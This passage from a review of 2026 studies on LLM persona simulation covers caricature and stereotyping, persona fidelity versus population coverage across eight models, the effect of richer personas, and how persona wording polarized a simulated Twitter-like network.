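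A persona with a low caricature score can still produce stereotypes. The woman persona was among the least caricatured, but when GPT-4 wrote as a woman with no assigned topic, one comment praised a new vacuum cleaner for making her cleaning routine easier. Other simulated comments by women also contained gender stereotypes.

Persona detection tests like PersonaChat's could reward caricature, because they favor models that keep mentioning their personas. Liu and colleagues applied the CoMPosT measures to their own data and found less exaggeration when the persona's view was unusual for its group (0.114) than when it was not (0.146). Unusual details may reduce caricature, although models sometimes fail to follow them.

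### Faithful personas and varied populations

A model could portray each persona convincingly and still produce a population unlike any real one. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with 1,144 personas. Each persona had 26 attributes, including age, politics, hobbies and a level (low, neutral or high) for each of five personality traits. The models answered a 44-question personality test in character.

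The researchers measured persona fidelity as the rank correlation between the assigned trait levels and the scores on the test. They measured exaggeration with Cohen's d:

d = (average score of "high" personas − average score of "low" personas) / standard deviation within the two groups

If high personas average 4.5 on a five-point scale, low personas average 1.5, and the standard deviation is 0.5, then d is 6. d rises if the groups move apart or if the personas within each group become more alike.

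The last column of the table shows coverage, which measures how much of the variety in 2,058 Americans' answers a model reproduced. The method draws a neighborhood around each person's answers and calculates the share that contain at least one persona.

| Model | Fidelity | d | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.94 | 13.7 | 0.64 |
| HER-32B | 0.93 | 11.0 | 0.38 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.92 | 9.6 | 0.56 |
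| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.92 | 7.8 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.92 | 7.7 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.81 | 4.2 | 0.80 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.80 | 4.1 | 0.16 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.41 | 1.1 | 0.06 |

Every model with fidelity above 0.9 had a d above 6. Some of that difference is expected, because the personas were high or low on a trait by design. If a trait follows a bell curve, the top third of people differ from the bottom third by a d of about 4.1. The five most faithful models had a d roughly two to three times that, so they did exaggerate the traits. Xiao and colleagues overstate the problem, however, by comparing the models' d with typical personality differences between human groups, which are about 0.1 to 0.5, and with a common rule of thumb that calls 2 "huge".

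But exaggerating these personality traits is different from stereotyping a social group. A persona described as highly extraverted is supposed to sound extraverted. The experiment also looked for group effects in 131 moral dilemmas, where a persona's political ideology explained at most 0.5 percent of the variation in any model's answers. The prompt may have reduced this effect, since it told each persona to judge as an impartial observer. Whether a label dominates therefore seems to depend heavily on the question.

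Lower fidelity did not make the population more humanlike either. MiniMax-M2-Her followed its personas least and had by far the lowest coverage, so letting a persona drift would be a poor way to reduce stereotypes. Fidelity alone also does not predict coverage. Qwen3-4B and CoSER-Llama-8B had almost the same fidelity, but Qwen3-4B had the highest coverage and CoSER-Llama-8B the second-lowest.

Training a model to play characters reduced variety. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on literary characters lowered its coverage from 0.47 to 0.16, and the resulting model, CoSER-Llama-8B, chose the neutral option for 84 percent of the personality questions. Similar training lowered Qwen3-32B's coverage from 0.64 to 0.56. Fidelity also fell in both cases, so closer adherence to the persona cannot explain the loss of variety. The study tested mostly small open models, so it does not show how the strongest current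 models would behave.

### Does a richer persona help?

*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) found that adding detail to personas can make them more alike, even though more detail should leave less room for stereotypes if stereotypes fill the gaps in a persona. The researchers started with only age and gender, then added attributes such as education, decision-making style and background. In a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, the average distance between the personas' activations fell from 14.38 to 5.90, or about 59 percent. It fell by only about 35 percent in the base version of the model, so post-training seems to strengthen the effect.

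Similar activations do not necessarily lead to similar replies, but the researchers also found that detailed customer profiles were worse than personas with only an age and a gender at predicting whether a marketing email would get high or low engagement. The detailed profiles gave correct predictions 59 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the simpler personas.

One reason may be that a model does not use all the details it receives. Xiao and colleagues' personas stated their gender in 89 percent of their self-introductions and their country in 86 percent, but their age in only 30 percent and their social class in 23 percent. A model may express class indirectly, through a job or a neighborhood, and their keyword search would miss this.

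The choice of details in a persona matters more than the number. Bang and colleagues gave each persona a level of interest in politics, a set of personal values, and views on some issues that differed from those of most people with similar politics. They assigned these at random, without using any real person's answers. They compared seven types of persona at the same level of reliability, after adjusting each party's totals to match real surveys. In all six combinations of model and survey, their personas most closely reproduced the real links between people's opinions. This is good evidence for the reply to the typicality argument, because stable individual differences made personas steady without making every member of a party the same. The individuals are invented, so the method makes a population more realistic but can't be used to learn what a particular person thinks.

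No fixed description can cover every situation. In *Personas Are Not People*, Harry and Feng (2026) give the example of a resident who ignores a flood warning from the city but leaves at once when a neighbor knocks. A persona described as "distrusts authorities" suggests that no warning will work. They prove, under two assumptions, that a simulation with fixed personas cannot reproduce person-specific reactions to a situation, however detailed the personas are. In their alternative, the simulated person's identity, such as parent or employee, changes with the situation. This produced more realistic variation in personality but did not reproduce the main finding of a real survey about recruitment ads for clinical trials.

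### A few sentences can polarize a network

A persona's wording can also exaggerate individual facts. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) simulated a Twitter-like network with 500 agents based on respondents to a 2020 US election survey. They turned each respondent's answers into sentences. For example, they turned a rating of 10 or below out of 100 for a politician into a statement that the person hated that politician.

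With the full personas, agents formed almost no ties across party lines. The researchers then removed the sentences about whom the agent loved or hated, its party and its past vote, but kept its ideology and the issues it cared about. The share of ties across party lines rose towards the 21.5 percent found in a real network of US legislators. Removing the same information only from the agents' public profiles had little effect, so the polarization came mainly from the persona in each agent's own prompt.

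Adding unrelated information did not reduce political polarization, which stayed the same when half the agents also loved soccer and half hated it. Michailidis and colleagues suggest that a survey records a person's position but not how much it matters to that person, while a model treats every sentence in a persona as an instruction. An agent based on a voter who dislikes a politician but rarely thinks about politics would then act on that dislike all the time.

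No version of the persona matched all the real data. Removing only the sentences about love and hate made the agents' feelings towards the two parties match the survey, but every agent still called the other party's members hypocritical, selfish and mean. With all the partisan sentences removed, 46 percent of Democratic agents said they would follow a Republican, whereas 33 percent of liberals in a real network followed conservatives. A developer who adjusts a persona until one result looks realistic may therefore still exaggerate or hide other differences between groups.
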